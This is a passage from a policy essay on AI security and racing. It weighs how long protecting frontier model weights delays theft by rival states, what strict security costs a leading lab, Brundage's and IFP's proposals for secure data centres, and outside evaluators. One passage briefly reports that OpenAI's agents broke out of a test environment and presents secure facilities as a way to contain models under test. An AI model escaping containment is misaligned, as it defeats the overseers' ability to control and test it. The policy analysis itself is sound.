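Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that President Donald Trump opposed calls to slow AI development because "whoever wins AI wins", while also saying that the United States was ahead of China. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what it means to lead, and on which abilities, by how much and for how long. Without answers, nobody can say when the American lead is large enough to allow a slowdown.

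Anthropic has given up a little of its own lead. Besides the 14-day wait, it has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes Amodei's statement that this was "to improve its security and alignment". Six weeks is about a sixth of an eight-month lead. The delay shows that a company will sometimes slow down without being forced to, but it is much shorter than a year or two, and Anthropic can reverse it at any time.

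If Qian is right, security protects just as many months, but people are less likely to use them for caution. Anyone who wants to delay theft in order to slow down therefore also needs a policy that commits the leader to slowing down, such as the legal waiting period. Repairing software doesn't require that commitment, because the work can go ahead while the leader continues at full speed.

### What security costs the leader

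Brundage thinks security measures hurt a company more by slowing it down than by the money they require. Limiting who can handle the weights makes it harder for some staff to contribute, and dividing research into compartments means fewer people look at each problem. The company can't require security clearances for everyone, because many of its researchers aren't American citizens. He warns that the most extreme measures could destroy the advantage they are supposed to protect.

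If strict security makes the leader's research 10% slower for a year, a rival that would have needed six months to match the leader's newest model needs 4.8 months. A 12-month delay then gains 3.8 months instead of 5. If the research is 42% slower, the gain disappears.

The same slowdown does less harm when *L* is 24. If theft is held off for 13 months, the rival would need 11 months more than that to catch up through its own research. If the leader works at three times the rival's pace, each month of progress it loses shortens the rival's task by three months, so the leader could work about 30% slower for a year without losing any of the 12 months gained. Automated research would therefore make strict security easier to justify, provided automation did lengthen *L*.

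These calculations leave out domestic competitors. A company that works 10% slower than an American rival with lax security loses over a month to that rival each year, and its whole lead may be only a few months. It also can't be sure of benefiting from its tighter security, because a theft might never become public or hurt the company. It would be giving up speed to prevent harm that would fall mostly on the country. A common security standard would reduce this problem by slowing every company about equally.

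### Protecting only the weights

Because of the cost, Brundage proposes protecting fewer things very well. He admits that attackers have the advantage. Chinese hackers took millions of security clearance applications from the American government, and Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium plant at Natanz despite very serious precautions. But he points out that nobody has stolen and used a nuclear weapon, although plenty of people would like to. Companies also protect the secret keys that internet security relies on, while billions of people depend on those keys every day.

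He thinks model weights could be as hard to steal, because staff and customers can send questions to a model and get answers back without having the file. In the successful scenario he describes, weights leave a data centre only if several people approve, while guards and inspectors watch the site and well-funded testers repeatedly try to defeat the system. A company could choose how strict to be with each model, using what he calls a "security vs. convenience" knob.

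His comparison with keys makes protection look a little easier than it is, since a key can sit in one guarded device and a frontier model runs on thousands of chips. Many experts consider certain chip features essential for protecting weights, but those features didn't work for full-size models when he wrote, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. He wants governments and charities to pay for research on those features and for openly published designs that any company could use. His argument shows that protection is plausible, but it doesn't establish how many months of delay a company would get, and *d* remains the least certain number in any calculation of this kind.

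IFP expects foreign states to prioritize stealing the weights once an American company has a model that can fully automate AI research, because they could use it to automate training their own models. It recommends that the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and the government's AI standards centre agree on guidelines for stopping state attackers, up to RAND's security level 5. The same bodies would then build a prototype secure data centre, where companies could move their most sensitive models "if the situation demands it".

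RAND, cited by IFP, estimates the cost at $37–50 million for a small proof of concept and $277–345 million for a full-scale version. The full-scale version would cost about a third as much as Stuxnet, the cyberattack on Natanz, reportedly did. The cost is unlikely to be the obstacle.

The pilot would run finished models, so it wouldn't protect weights while a company is still training them. Most of the chips that a leader needs for experiments when automating its research would also stay outside. A thief might therefore still get a slightly earlier version of the model. But the facility would have a benefit that doesn't depend on *L* and would remain even if every rival were only a month behind. IFP notes that a secure data centre would also make it harder for a model under test to break out, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

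### Whether protection encourages racing

If a rival can steal the winner's model within a month, winning the race to build it is worth little, and losing the race isn't a disaster. Security that delays theft makes winning more valuable and losing worse. In the example with *s* at 1, a 12-month delay and *L* at 24, the winner has the model alone for 13 months instead of one. Both sides then have more reason to hurry, which could cancel some of the caution that the delay was supposed to allow.

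This objection is sound in principle, but the evidence from 2026 doesn't suggest that easy theft slows anyone down. By IFP's account, states could already steal frontier models, and American companies were accelerating anyway. They build models mainly to sell them, and foreign theft does little to reduce those sales. They might move even faster with better security, but nobody has measured this.

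Poor security is also unlikely to last, since a theft like the one in *AI 2027* would probably prompt the government to step in. If strong security is coming anyway, having it before the first important theft gives the leader a longer lead and more to offer in negotiations.

The objection that security encourages racing is stronger when the rival has more chips. A thief with a sixteenth of the leader's chips soon falls behind again, so theft takes away little of the winner's prize and discourages little racing. A thief with half of the leader's chips would stay close, so the possibility of theft might discourage racing a good deal. But that thief would also gain more from a stolen model, so security is most likely to encourage a race in the same circumstances where it does the most good.

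Rivals may also race because they can't see how far ahead the other side is. A state that has stolen the leader's best model knows roughly where the leader stands, but one that hasn't may assume the worst. Bauschard asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei seems to want. During the Cold War, each side at times assumed the worst about the other's nuclear missiles. But counting a rival's missiles doesn't add to a state's own, while stealing a model to find out how good it is gives the thief the model and a faster way to improve it.

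The leader could instead let a rival query its best model without handing over the weights. But the rival couldn't be sure that the model was the leader's best, or that the leader hadn't weakened it first. IFP wants a consortium of government and industry to develop ways of checking such claims, along with a data centre whose use outsiders could fully verify. Until something like that works, better security will worry the rival as well as reassure the leader.

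### Secrecy and outside checks

Strict secrecy would also make it harder for the leader's own government and public to find out that a model is dangerous. A company could use a powerful model internally for months while few outsiders knew what it could do.

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each company with access like an employee's, as some bank supervisors do. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help judge how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this in September and had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November. Amodei also wants the law to require risk assessments, testing and audits.

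Protecting the weights needn't interfere with any of this, because evaluators can test a model thoroughly without a copy of the file, but protecting research methods does, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed. A company that guards its weights strictly and its methods less so will leak more ideas to followers, which shortens *L*, but outsiders will have a better chance of learning how fast its research is accelerating.
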